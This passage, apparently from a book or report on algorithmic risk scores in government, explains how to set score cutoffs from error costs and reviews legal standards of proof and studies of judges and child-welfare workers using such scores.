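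Berman's hypothetical car now has a close real counterpart. Forbes reported in 2023 that police in Westchester County, New York, had stopped a driver after software searched a database of licence plate records and marked his trips as typical of drug trafficking. They found crack cocaine and a gun, and he pleaded guilty. The police had a better case than they would with a score based on age or address, because the software relied on where the car had been and an officer could have described those trips in court. But people also make short, regular trips to see their children or visit a sick parent, and a judge would want to know how many drivers with the same pattern were carrying nothing illegal.

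Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of personal data. According to the Act's preamble, people should be judged on their actual behaviour, not solely on traits such as nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt or type of car. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

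This is close to Berman's position, and the exception resembles the Terry standard. But the ban is narrower than it sounds, mainly because of the word "solely." A developer could argue that a points system like Los Angeles's falls outside the ban because handgun arrests are verifiable facts linked to crime, although an arrest in 2015 has little connection to what the person is doing today. The first version of Chicago's list might also fall outside it, because it predicted who would be murdered rather than who would commit a crime. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also exclude most forecasts about places. Police tools that assess a person's risk of offending without relying only on profiling remain legal, but the Act classes them as high-risk and requires human oversight. An officer would consult a score like the one for New York's weapon stops only after noticing a suspicious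 object or bulge, so it would probably qualify for the exception if the officer had really seen one.

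## Setting the cutoff

Once an agency has chosen a label, a time window and the evidence its model may use, the model can score every case. Someone must still decide how high a score has to be before the agency acts. In the licensing example, a higher cutoff means fewer needless suspensions but more missed crashes, and the model's accuracy does not determine which cutoff is best.

### From costs to a cutoff, and back

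Suppose that a driver has a probability *p* of crashing. Let *C*<sub>FP</sub> be the cost of a false positive, here a needless suspension, and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a false negative, here a missed crash. If the agency suspends the driver, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>, because there is a 1 − *p* chance that the suspension was needless. If it leaves the driver alone, the expected cost is *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>. It should suspend when leaving the driver alone costs more:

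*p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub> > (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>

Collecting the terms with *p* on one side and dividing gives the cutoff:

*p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>)

The cutoff depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so nobody has to put a price on a crash. If the agency considers a missed crash five times as bad as a needless suspension, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 5), or about 16.7%. No driver in the example scores between 10% and 20%, so the agency would suspend the 200 drivers who score 20% or higher. If a needless suspension counts as 1 and a missed crash as 5, the errors add up to less this way than if the agency suspended drivers from 10% or 60% upwards.

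| Lowest score suspended | Needless suspensions | Missed crashes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 410 | 10 | 460 |
| 20% | 140 | 40 | 340 |
| 60% | 20 | 70 | 370 |

The formula also works backwards. If an agency already has a cutoff *t*, it is acting as though

*C*<sub>FN</sub> / *C*<sub>FP</sub> = (1 − *t*) / *t*.

A cutoff of 20% implies that a missed crash is four times as bad as a needless suspension. A cutoff of 60% implies that a needless suspension is one and a half times as bad as a crash that injures someone. An official who chose 60% because it seemed safely above "probably" might not realize that it implies this.

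Legal scholars have proposed similar formulas for police searches. Goldberg, in *Getting Beyond Intuition in the Probable Cause Inquiry*, quotes one by Craig Lerner:

*P* × *V* > (1 − *P*) × (*C* × *m*)

*P* is the chance that the search succeeds, *V* is the value of a successful search, *C* is the loss of privacy, and *m* gives that loss more weight for especially stigmatising searches. Crespo's *Probable Cause Pluralism* gives Lerner's test in a simpler form, *P* × *V* > *C*. The longer formula counts the loss of privacy only when a search fails, while the simpler one counts it for every search. If *V* is five times *C* and *m* is 1, the cutoff is 16.7% under the longer formula and 20% under the simpler one. Choosing between them is a moral question about whether a guilty person's loss of privacy should count.

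The cost formula makes two other assumptions that an agency should check. The first is that the action is completely effective, but some suspended drivers will drive anyway. If suspension prevents only half of the crashes, its benefit is half as large, and with a cost ratio of five the cutoff rises from 16.7% to 1/(1 + 2.5), or about 28.6%. The second is that one pair of costs applies to everybody. Losing a licence is a nuisance for someone who lives beside a railway station, but a rural nurse may lose her job. If suspending her needlessly is three times as bad as the formula assumes, her cutoff should be 3/(3 + 5), or 37.5%. An agency that sets a single cutoff is choosing to ignore such differences, perhaps with good reason, because it cannot measure them fairly.

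### Whether the law supplies a number

US law does not state the probability that a legal standard requires. In Maryland v. Pringle (2003), the Supreme Court called probable cause "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages." If the law did state a probability, an agency could set a cutoff without assigning values to errors.

Judges give numbers for legal standards when asked. In a 1981 questionnaire reported in *Burdens of Proof* (1982), McCauliff asked all federal district and circuit judges and the Supreme Court justices how much certainty, from 0% to 100%, each of nine legal phrases required. The average answer was 29.59% for reasonable suspicion (164 judges) and 44.52% for probable cause (166 judges).

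The judges' answers varied widely around the averages, ranging from 10% to 90% for probable cause. Suppose that police want to search a house and everyone agrees that there is a 45% chance of finding evidence. The outcome would depend on which judge was on duty, because by their own figures 78 of the 166 judges would find probable cause and 88 would not. At 35%, only 34 would find it, and at 55%, 130 would.

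The average for reasonable suspicion, 0.2959, implies that failing to stop an offender is about 2.4 times (0.7041/0.2959) as bad as stopping an innocent person. By the same arithmetic, the New York stops with less than a 1% chance of finding a weapon made sense only if missing a weapon was more than 99 times as bad as a needless stop.

The average for probable cause implies a ratio of only about 1.25. If missing an offender is equally bad in both situations, a needless arrest is about 1.9 times as bad as a needless stop. That is hard to believe, since a stop may last ten minutes and an arrest can mean a night in jail. The judges were probably not weighing these harms when they answered. An average can also imply a ratio that no judge's answer implies. A judge who answers 10% implies a ratio of 9 and one who answers 50% a ratio of 1, but their average answer of 30% implies 2.3.

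A later survey also found that judges disagree, but its figures differ. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports the answers of 124 judges, nearly all from state courts, who attended training conferences between 2007 and 2012. They put reasonable suspicion at 42.1% on average, which lowers the implied cost ratio from 2.4 to 1.4. These answers had a standard deviation of 22.5 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary civil standard of proof. How long the judges had served, whether they were elected and what kinds of cases they heard explained almost none of the variation. They also put probable cause at 49.7%, close to their 54.4% for the civil standard, although the law treats probable cause as clearly lower. The judges were not a random sample, so the increase since 1981 may reflect who attended the conferences.

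Many of the judges who wrote to McCauliff disliked assigning percentages to standards of proof. The most common complaint was that percentages are misleading because the standards require qualitative judgments. Others called percentages mechanical and unknown to the law, or said that their meaning changes with context. One judge left reasonable suspicion blank because he had "never heard of this one," although the Supreme Court had set out that standard in Terry v. Ohio 13 years earlier.

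The most useful objection for anyone designing a cutoff was that a percentage is only a "multiplier," and the judge does not know what the "multiplicand" should be. A 30% chance that police will arrest a man within two years is very different from a 30% chance that he has a gun in his pocket now. An agency that applied the survey's 29.59% to a two-year risk score would be using a number the judges had given for something else. McCauliff did not propose this. She doubted that percentages should ever appear in jury instructions, and used them mainly to argue that judges needed fewer, clearer standards.

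### Kerr, Goldberg and Crespo on putting a number on probable cause

In *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr (2011) argues that putting a number on probable cause would make judges less accurate. When police apply for a search warrant, they give the judge a sworn statement of the evidence that points to the suspect. They usually leave out the investigative methods they tried without success, and they do not mention the ones they never tried.

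Kerr imagines an application to search a room in a Harvard dormitory for marijuana. The only evidence is a reliable study that found marijuana in 60% of Harvard's dormitory rooms. Most people hesitate to approve the search because they sense that something is missing, and Kerr thinks they are right. Suppose an undercover investigation had linked half of the rooms to drugs, but not this one. If, to invent a figure, 90% of the linked rooms contain marijuana, only 30% of the others do, since the average is 60%. Suppose also that the police own a cheap and highly accurate marijuana detector and chose not to use it at this door, perhaps because they suspected it would find nothing.

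A judge with a vague standard can act on that unease. Kerr argues that a judge with a fixed cutoff of, say, 50% would compare it with the 60% in the application and sign the warrant. Psychologists have found that people estimating a probability tend to rely on whatever figure resembles the answer, and Kerr expects judges to do this more under a numerical standard.

Goldberg replies that the example concerns a statistic about a group, while police increasingly rely on devices that produce evidence about a particular person or place. During a training exercise, for instance, a drug-sniffing dog called Moose signalled drugs in a storage locker. The police then sought a warrant based on the signal and the tenant's earlier drug convictions. Whether they had probable cause depended largely on how often Moose was right.

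Courts already compare such rates with an unstated number. In 2011 a federal appeals court accepted a dog whose signals suggested a 58% chance of finding drugs, but said it hesitated to "get into the business of affixing figures on probable cause." Other courts have accepted 55% and 60%. Goldberg would have courts state a minimum, slightly below 50%, for cases in which a device's accuracy is decisive. The rate would have to come from real searches like the one in question. When there is other evidence, the minimum would be only a benchmark, and judges would have to avoid counting the same fact twice. For example, if police normally call for the dog when a driver seems nervous, the dog's success rate already reflects the nervousness.

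In Florida v. Harris (2013), the Supreme Court declined to require records of a dog's field performance and held that proper training or certification is normally enough. Goldberg reasonably criticises the decision because a dog that does well in a training centre may do badly at the roadside.

Kerr's argument is persuasive for evidence the police have selected, and Goldberg concedes that judges may feel compelled to accept a badly measured rate. But an agency that uses software to trigger an action has to set the cutoff as a number, because the program can't apply a vague one. The agency can still follow part of Kerr's advice by requiring officials to state which checks turned up nothing and which obvious ones they skipped.

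Crespo questions whether there should be one number. If the required certainty depends on the interests at stake, it should be lower for a brief stop than for an arrest. The Supreme Court already accepts this in practice. It has allowed building inspections on weaker evidence than a criminal search needs, partly because inspections intrude less and protect public health.

Weighing every case individually would be too much for courts, so Crespo proposes five settings. By default, the suspicion must be more likely true than not, which treats the interests of the state and the individual as roughly equal. A court could choose a lower or higher standard if it had a special reason. The two extremes, which Crespo thinks courts should rarely, if ever, use, would let the government search whatever the evidence, or forbid a search even if the government was certain of guilt. He admits that the default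 may not be ideal, but values it because people find it easy to understand.

Crespo tentatively rejects changing the standard only because a crime is serious, since courts have no workable way to rank offences. The cost formula, however, implies that a more serious crime justifies a search at a lower probability of success. In 1949 Justice Robert Jackson imagined police setting up a roadblock and searching every car that left a neighbourhood after someone had kidnapped a child. If they search 1,000 cars to find one child, each search has a 0.1% chance of success. By the formula, the searches are justified if failing to find the child is more than 999 times as bad as searching an innocent driver's car. Many people would accept that ratio for a kidnapped child, but not for the few bottles of bourbon in Jackson's other example. Crespo might allow the roadblock as an emergency. Goldberg cautions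 that if the standard varied with the crime, a court reviewing a search afterwards could adjust it to suit whatever crime the police had uncovered.

The main lesson for agencies is that each action needs its own cutoff, even when the same model produces the score. A welfare department might decide that a 15% risk is enough to offer a family free childcare, because a needless offer does little harm. Before using the same score for anything more intrusive, such as sending an investigator, it would have to reassess how much harm each kind of error would do.

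### A target share in Virginia

Agencies often choose cutoffs for reasons that have little to do with the legal standard. In the 1990s Virginia's legislature wanted fewer nonviolent offenders in prison. The state code, as published by FindLaw, requires the sentencing commission to develop an instrument that predicts the "relative risk" that a felon will become a threat to public safety. It also requires the commission to determine whether it can place 25% of eligible offenders in alternatives to prison with due regard for public safety.

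*Offender Risk Assessment in Virginia* (Ostrom, Kleiman and colleagues, 2002) evaluated the instrument in six of the state's 31 judicial circuits. The instrument covered people convicted of larceny, fraud or drug offences whom the sentencing guidelines would otherwise have sent to prison or jail. Officials added up points for 11 factors, including age and earlier convictions, and recommended an alternative punishment for anyone with nine points or fewer. The commission had chosen that cutoff to meet the 25% target. Judges could disagree and did in about a third of cases, usually without saying why.

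A target share is a sensible way to set a cutoff when the aim is to fill a limited number of places. For example, a treatment programme with 250 beds and 1,000 eligible people only has to rank them. Virginia's legislature also set its target openly, and the instrument could keep people out of prison who would otherwise have gone there. People with higher scores reoffended more, and Ostrom and colleagues estimated that the Virginia programme's benefits exceeded its costs, although the commission that built the instrument was a partner in the evaluation.

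But a judge cannot tell from the target how dangerous a recommended offender is. Suppose that the least risky quarter of offenders includes people with up to a 10% chance of another felony conviction. The police then stop charging minor shoplifters, and the least risky quarter of those who remain includes people with up to a 20% chance. To keep diverting 25%, the commission must now accept people it would have rejected the year before. If it keeps the cutoff at nine points, it will fall short of the target.

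### Ranks that move when other people arrive

Agencies create the same problem when they define "high risk" as a rank. For example, a hypothetical jail holds anyone in the riskiest 20% of people arrested each month. In March, police arrest 1,000 people, and the model estimates how likely each one is to miss a court date.

| Chance of missing court | Arrested in March | Held in March | Arrested in April | Held in April |
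|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 15% | 400 | 0 | 400 | 100 |
| 5% | 400 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

In April the police also arrest 500 people for dodging train fares, all of them very likely to come to court. The riskiest 20% is now 300 people instead of 200, so the jail holds another 100 people, whom it would have released in March. They have a 15% chance of missing court and count as "high risk" because the police arrested more low-risk people. By the cost formula, holding people at a 30% risk in March implied a ratio of about 2.3. Holding people at a 15% risk in April implies a ratio of about 5.7, although nobody at the jail has decided that missed court dates have become worse.

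An agency can avoid this by ranking people against a fixed set of past cases, as Allegheny County does with its cutoff of 18. Each rank then corresponds to the same estimated probability, and the share of people above the cutoff can rise or fall. But if the developers update the past cases, the probability behind each rank changes, even if the number on the screen and the written policy stay the same. Reviewers should ask what probability the cutoff represents, when somebody last calculated it, and which people the calculation covered.

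### The immigration detention tool

In New York, a federal risk tool's recommendations changed almost completely while the law stayed the same. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used the tool, called the Risk Classification Assessment, since 2012 to recommend whom to detain while an immigration case continues. It assesses how likely people are to flee and whether they are a danger to others. Evans and Koulish (2020) were the first to obtain and publish its method, in *Manipulating Risk*. Federal law allows officers to release many of the people they arrest, on bond or on a promise to appear, and requires them to consider each person individually.

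Hellerstein (2020), in *Velesaca v. Decker*, recounted the tool's history as described by lawyers for detained immigrants. The tool could originally recommend release, bond, detention without bond, or a decision by a supervisor. ICE removed the bond option in 2015 and the release option in 2017. After that, the tool could only recommend detention or pass the case to a supervisor.

David Hausman, a political scientist who gave evidence for the detainees, used ICE's New York records to measure how often officers detained people without bond when the tool had rated them a low danger and a low flight risk. From January 2013 to early June 2017, officers detained 465 of 874 such people, or 53%. From then until September 2019, they detained 310 of 322, or 96%.

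The government denied having a policy of refusing release. An ICE official said that most of the people arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges, that more people across the country were missing their hearings, and that officers still considered each case. The convictions and charges might explain a rise in detention overall, but they are a weak explanation for the rise among people whom ICE's own tool rated low on both risks. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), which brought the case with The Bronx Defenders, says the 2017 changes made the tool classify many more people as risks. If so, the people it still rated low should have been the safest to release.

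These figures cannot show how much of the change came from the software and how much from officers or their managers. According to The Daily Beast's *Is ICE's 'Risk Tool' Sentencing Innocents to COVID-19 Death?*, the judge in *Velesaca v. Decker* said it made no difference whether the tool, the officers or a supervisor was responsible, because there had been "a marked change." In March 2020 he ordered ICE's New York office to return to individual decisions. But that December, NYCLU (2020) told the court that ICE was still using the tool as modified in 2017. Bronx Times' *Bronx Defenders secure settlement with ICE to end its secret practice* reports that the parties later reached a settlement that gives everyone ICE arrests a right to a fair assessment for release.

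A tool that recommends detention at every score works like one with a cutoff of 0%. Under the cost formula, that cutoff makes sense only if detaining a harmless person has a cost of zero. The agency removed bond and release from the tool's recommendations, so an auditor who tested only the risk scores could have missed the change. Auditors need a dated record of every change to the cutoffs and to the action attached to each score, and of who approved it.

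### A sensitivity test for reviewers

Even an agency that values errors carefully will find a range of cutoffs it could defend. Reviewers can test how much the choice matters by moving the cutoff slightly and counting the people affected. Suppose the licensing agency replaces its model with one that scores the same 1,000 drivers on a finer scale. As before, 100 of them would crash if nobody intervened.

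| Cutoff | Drivers suspended | Would have crashed | Would not have crashed | Implied cost of a missed crash (needless suspension = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 60 | 30 | 30 | 3.2 |
| 22% | 110 | 41 | 69 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 210 | 61 | 149 | 4.0 |
| 18% | 360 | 88 | 272 | 4.6 |

Lowering the cutoff from 20% to 18% suspends another 150 people, 123 of whom would not have crashed. An official may have good reasons for thinking that a missed crash is several times as bad as a needless suspension, but is unlikely to have good reasons for choosing 4.6 times over 4.0. Yet that choice determines whether those 150 drivers are suspended. An error in the model can have the same effect. If its scores are two points too high, a cutoff of 20% suspends everyone whose true risk is 18% or more.

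Some cutoffs can move without changing who is flagged. With the agency's first model, any cutoff above 10% and up to 20% would have flagged the same 200 drivers, because no one scored between those values. Reviewers therefore need the distribution of scores near the cutoff as well as the overall error rates. They should also find out who has those scores. If most of the 150 drivers at 18% are over 75, moving the cutoff past 18% would mostly affect older drivers, even if it looks like a technical adjustment.

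The agency could also treat drivers near the cutoff differently, by suspending those at 22% and above and giving the 250 who score 18% or 20% a road test. A driver tested needlessly loses a morning instead of a licence, so a lower cutoff is easier to justify for the test. An examiner would also see how each tested driver drives.

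## Putting the score in front of a decision-maker

Most agencies that use a risk score leave the final decision to a person, who may override the score. This may restore the individual judgment that a strict cutoff removes, depending on how people decide cases when no rule binds them and how a score changes their decisions.

### What magistrates do with their discretion

In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, most people arrested for a misdemeanour go home without a bail hearing. The exceptions include people charged with domestic violence, repeat drunk driving or a new offence while on release. In these cases a magistrate hears from a prosecutor and a public defender. The magistrate then either releases the person on a personal bond, which is a promise to return to court, or requires a bond secured with money. To require money, the magistrate must find "clear and convincing" evidence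 that the person may flee or endanger the public. County staff send the magistrate a recommendation, but no cutoff binds the decision.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 of these decisions, made by 21 magistrates between 2020 and 2025. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for small decision trees that reproduced the decisions. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is 24 or younger. Many trees can fit the same decisions almost equally well, so the researchers collected every tree that came within 1% of the best one.

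About 18% of the decisions did not fit any of the good trees for the magistrate who made them. The researchers set these aside and built a new tree for each magistrate from the rest, with at most five levels of questions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree reproduced at least 85% of the remaining decisions. That figure overstates how rule-like the magistrates are, because the researchers had already removed the decisions that were hardest to predict. Before that, the best tree for each magistrate matched between about 60% and 99% of decisions.

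The magistrates relied on similar facts, above all the defendant's age and number of earlier warrants, but weighed them differently. The trees for two of the magistrates gave opposite results in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. Manchanda and colleagues also compared pairs of cases that looked alike in the court data. The results matched about 76% of the time when the same magistrate had decided both cases, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates had.

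The 55% agreement, which the researchers call close to random guessing, may be worse than that. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, and two magistrates who each refused at random at that rate would agree about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). The lower figure suggests some magistrates are much stricter than others, unless it comes from how the researchers sampled the pairs. The magistrates also had somewhat different kinds of cases, and two cases that match in the data may differ in ways nobody recorded. But unrecorded differences also affect pairs where the same magistrate decided both cases, so they can't easily explain the whole drop from 76% to 55%.

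The researchers then read the files for 100 of the decisions that no good tree had predicted. All involved a mistake on a form, charges in another county, or details that the magistrate knew but the database lacked. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. Another had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle. A third had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child. The database recorded both attacks as the same class of family assault, but the magistrate granted a personal bond only to the man who had slammed the door.

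A cutoff based on the court data would treat those two men alike, but it would also make a defendant's freedom depend less on which magistrate is on duty. An agency that adds a score to a system like Harris County's would like to keep magistrates' ability to distinguish between such men while reducing the large differences between one magistrate's decisions and another's.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

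In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested whether a score can do this in child protection. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, a computer randomly determined which families' scores the teams could see. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

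Like the Allegheny tool, the Colorado tool ranked children from 1 to 20 by how likely the county was to remove them from home within two years. It used the family's history with child protection but not the new allegation. The teams heard the allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score. They were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

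Grimon and Mills then followed the children through hospital records from the whole state. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a fall of about 0.03 per child from an average of 0.17. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% standard. Six kinds of hospital visit all became less common, and the fall in an index combining them met the 5% standard (p = 0.046), but the researchers had not specified the index before the trial. This is fairly good evidence that showing teams the score protected children, though one more trial could change that conclusion.

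The teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they saw the score, and in both groups they investigated high scorers about as often as low scorers, so they did not achieve this by following the score. They seem to have chosen better in other ways. Investigators, who did not see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen it, compared with 6% when it had not. Children the teams chose not to investigate also had fewer later hospital visits when the team had seen the score.

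Grimon and Mills think that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed. When they had the score, teams more often wrote about siblings and custody and used words such as "new" and "prior". Almost all of the benefit came in harder cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. These findings fit the explanation, but the trial did not test it directly. A reminder to think about the family's history might have had some of the same effect.

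### What a mandatory cutoff would have done

State law did not allow decisions to be based on the score alone, so no group in the trial used it that way. A clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the child's score is low, and the county should not investigate a call that doesn't describe abuse or neglect under state law, however high the score. Grimon and Mills therefore had to estimate what a stricter use of the score would have achieved.

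One of their estimates concerns a rule like Allegheny's, under which the highest scores lead to an investigation. Such a rule matters only for high-scoring children whom workers would otherwise not investigate. When teams could not see the score, the children who scored 20 and were not investigated later had hospital records nearly 0.6 standard deviations worse than average, so a mandatory cutoff might have helped them. The gap was only about 0.1 standard deviations when teams could see the score. Those teams had apparently already found most of the endangered children, so a mandatory cutoff would mainly have added visits to families in no unusual danger. The estimate is uncertain because few children scored 20.

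Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the score had made every decision. They took the children whose teams had not seen a score, ranked them by score, and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30%. This produced three situations:

- Where the workers had made the same choice as the score, the researchers used the child's actual hospital record.
- Where the workers had investigated a child whom the score would have skipped, the researchers assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm. This assumption favours the score.
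- Where the score would have sent an investigator and the workers had not, the researchers tried a range of values for how much a visit would have helped.

Even on these terms, workers who could see the score did slightly better than the score alone under any realistic assumption about how much a visit helps, though the difference was within the margin of error. Using the score alone would also have meant investigating a larger share of Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did, with no sign that this would have protected those children better.

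These results depend on the model's limited inputs. The workers had a large advantage because they heard the allegation, which was not part of the model's data. They might add less to a model that could also analyse the caller's account.

### When the score was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County allowed researchers to test whether people can catch a model's mistakes. After the tool's launch, the fault set some of its inputs to zero, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the scores they should have seen.

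The tool marked the highest-risk reports as mandatory investigations, although a supervisor could still decide against one. Screeners and supervisors investigated 66% of the reports with this mark, and 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families investigated in that range.

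The staff may not have noticed the fault. They still heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they probably reached much the same view as they would have without a score. The correction was also partial, since most reports with a mistaken mark still led to an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these screeners had learned the job before the tool existed. People who have always worked with a score may be worse at managing without one, which is a good reason to train new staff on cases with the score hidden.

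### Overrides and racial disparity in Allegheny

Screeners also departed from scores that the tool had calculated correctly. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared screeners' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more and no others. The county later sent the researchers better data, and the table gives the recalculated figures from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

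| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Workers using the tool produced a much smaller racial gap than the score alone would have. But the gap had been almost as small before the tool arrived, so their discretion mainly kept the score from widening it. The size of the difference also depends on the hypothetical cutoff. A cutoff of 15 gave nearly the largest gap of any from 10 upwards, although the workers' gap was smaller than the score's at every cutoff the researchers tried.

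Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 workers to find out why they departed from the score. The most common complaint was that the tool gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services and too little to what the caller had just reported. One family scored 20, but the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no point in an investigation. Another screener wanted to investigate a family with a very low score because the mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who disregarded a prison term from ten years earlier because it had "nothing to do with what's going on today." Several workers said they did not base decisions on race, but five said they adjusted for callers who report Black families too readily.

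It is less clear whether these departures made the decisions more accurate. In the original data, the score alone was right more often than the workers (51.0% to 46.5%), but in the new data the workers were right more often (50.4% to 48.4%). A decision to investigate counted as right if a court later removed the child or someone soon made another report. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell which was more accurate. They added that this measure is a poor test of the workers' decisions, because the workers were trying to keep children safe, not to predict the events that the tool predicts.

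Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, give the tool more of the credit. Two of the three helped build it. They compared reports from 2010 to 2019, before and after the tool was introduced. The gap between reports with Black children and reports with only white children fell by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.9. Among the highest-scoring reports, which the county investigates by default, it fell by 6.0 points, or 65%. This is a smaller effect than in the 2023 version of the study that the county cites. The overall gap grew again in later years, but the improvement among the highest-scoring reports lasted.

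The studies' findings differ partly because Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with those a machine would make alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with workers' own past decisions. Both findings can be right, since workers may correct for a score that exaggerates the danger in some Black families, while the default makes it harder for them to overlook white families with high scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues' results support this explanation. The share of reports in which workers declined to investigate and a child later entered foster care fell by 22% for white families and 11% for Black families. That comparison still uses removal to measure danger.

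### Judges in Virginia, Kentucky and Wisconsin

Risk scores have disappointed many people who hoped they would improve decisions in criminal courts. Manchanda and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model that made bail decisions could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Simulations like this assume judges would follow the model.

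In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how judges used risk scores at sentencing in Virginia, where the legislature wanted to divert a quarter of eligible offenders from prison. Judges responded to the scores by giving shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer sentences to people with high ones. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that people reoffended less, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

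Part of the reason was youth, which raises the risk of reoffending but reduces blame. Judges regularly gave young defendants lighter sentences than their scores suggested. These overrides are mistakes if the only aim is to prevent crime, but many are probably correct if the sentence must also be proportionate. In those cases, a judge who followed the score would have given up part of the legal standard. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier studies may have exaggerated how badly judges predict, because leniency towards the young looks like a prediction error.

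Discretion had a worse effect in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without a money payment the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could override the default if they gave a reason. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), by the economist Alex Albright, examines the results. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, the gap in money bail between Black and white defendants became larger than it had been before the scores, and larger than the recommendations alone would have produced.

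De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two causes that Albright identified. Judges in counties with a larger white population followed the recommendations more often, so white defendants were more likely to benefit from them. Judges also overrode recommendations for release more often when the defendant was Black, even though the default was equally lenient for everyone at the same risk level.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers led by Kosuke Imai ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool based on age and criminal history. A judge received the tool's report in only some cases, chosen at random. In the preliminary results, the report made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did after release. There was weak evidence that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. A later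 analysis by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following them automatically would generally have been worse. Random assignment makes this good evidence about that judge, but weak evidence about judges in general because the trial included no others.

### Why the results differ

In Colorado, the teams and the model had different information, which explains some of the contrast with the courts. The teams knew the allegation, which was not in the model's data, and the model summarised long, messy records that the teams had little time to read. A judge at a bail hearing already has the defendant's age and criminal record, so a score based on those facts adds less.

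The Colorado teams also had to decide unanimously, so a worker who wanted to disregard a high score, or to investigate a family on a vague suspicion, had to persuade several colleagues. Allegheny's screeners shared an office and often asked one another about difficult reports. Judges, by contrast, usually decide alone. Discussion plausibly exposes weak reasons for an override, but there is little direct evidence of this. Grimon and Mills found that some disparities shrank more in larger teams, but team size was not random, and they could not show that larger teams prevented more harm.

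People sometimes depart from a score because they have a goal that the label leaves out. The Virginia judges cared about blame as well as reoffending. Colorado's workers may have considered whether another visit would help, which is different from whether the child was at risk. The county had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the past year, and one more visit might have achieved little. Better training or a more accurate model would not remove these overrides, because the people making them are not trying to predict the label.

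Fear of blame can also push decisions in one direction. Newspapers may name a judge who releases someone who then kills a person, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble. In a later paper on Kentucky, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a recommendation of leniency made judges more lenient in borderline cases, apart from any effect of the score behind it. Albright attributes this to judges having some protection from blame if they follow a recommendation and things go wrong. In child protection, the publicised mistake is usually a failure to visit a child who later dies, so a default of not investigating could give workers similar protection.

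Nobody varied these factors one at a time, and the studies also differ in their tools, laws and outcomes. An agency therefore cannot assume its staff will behave like the Colorado teams just because they also have the final say.

### Four ways to use a score

Agencies can vary how much a score binds the person who sees it. Suppose the licensing agency uses a cutoff of 20% and must decide about two drivers. Ana scores 60% because of several crashes, but she has since had cataract surgery. Ben scores 10%, but he has begun to have blackouts. The model has no data on the surgery or the blackouts.

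| Design | Ana (60%, eyesight restored) | Ben (10%, blackouts) |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory score | The examiner decides | The examiner decides |
| Rebuttable presumption | Loses her licence unless the examiner justifies an exception | Keeps his licence unless the examiner justifies an exception |
| Mandatory action | Loses her licence | Keeps his licence |
| Score that may only favour the driver | The examiner decides without the score | Keeps his licence |

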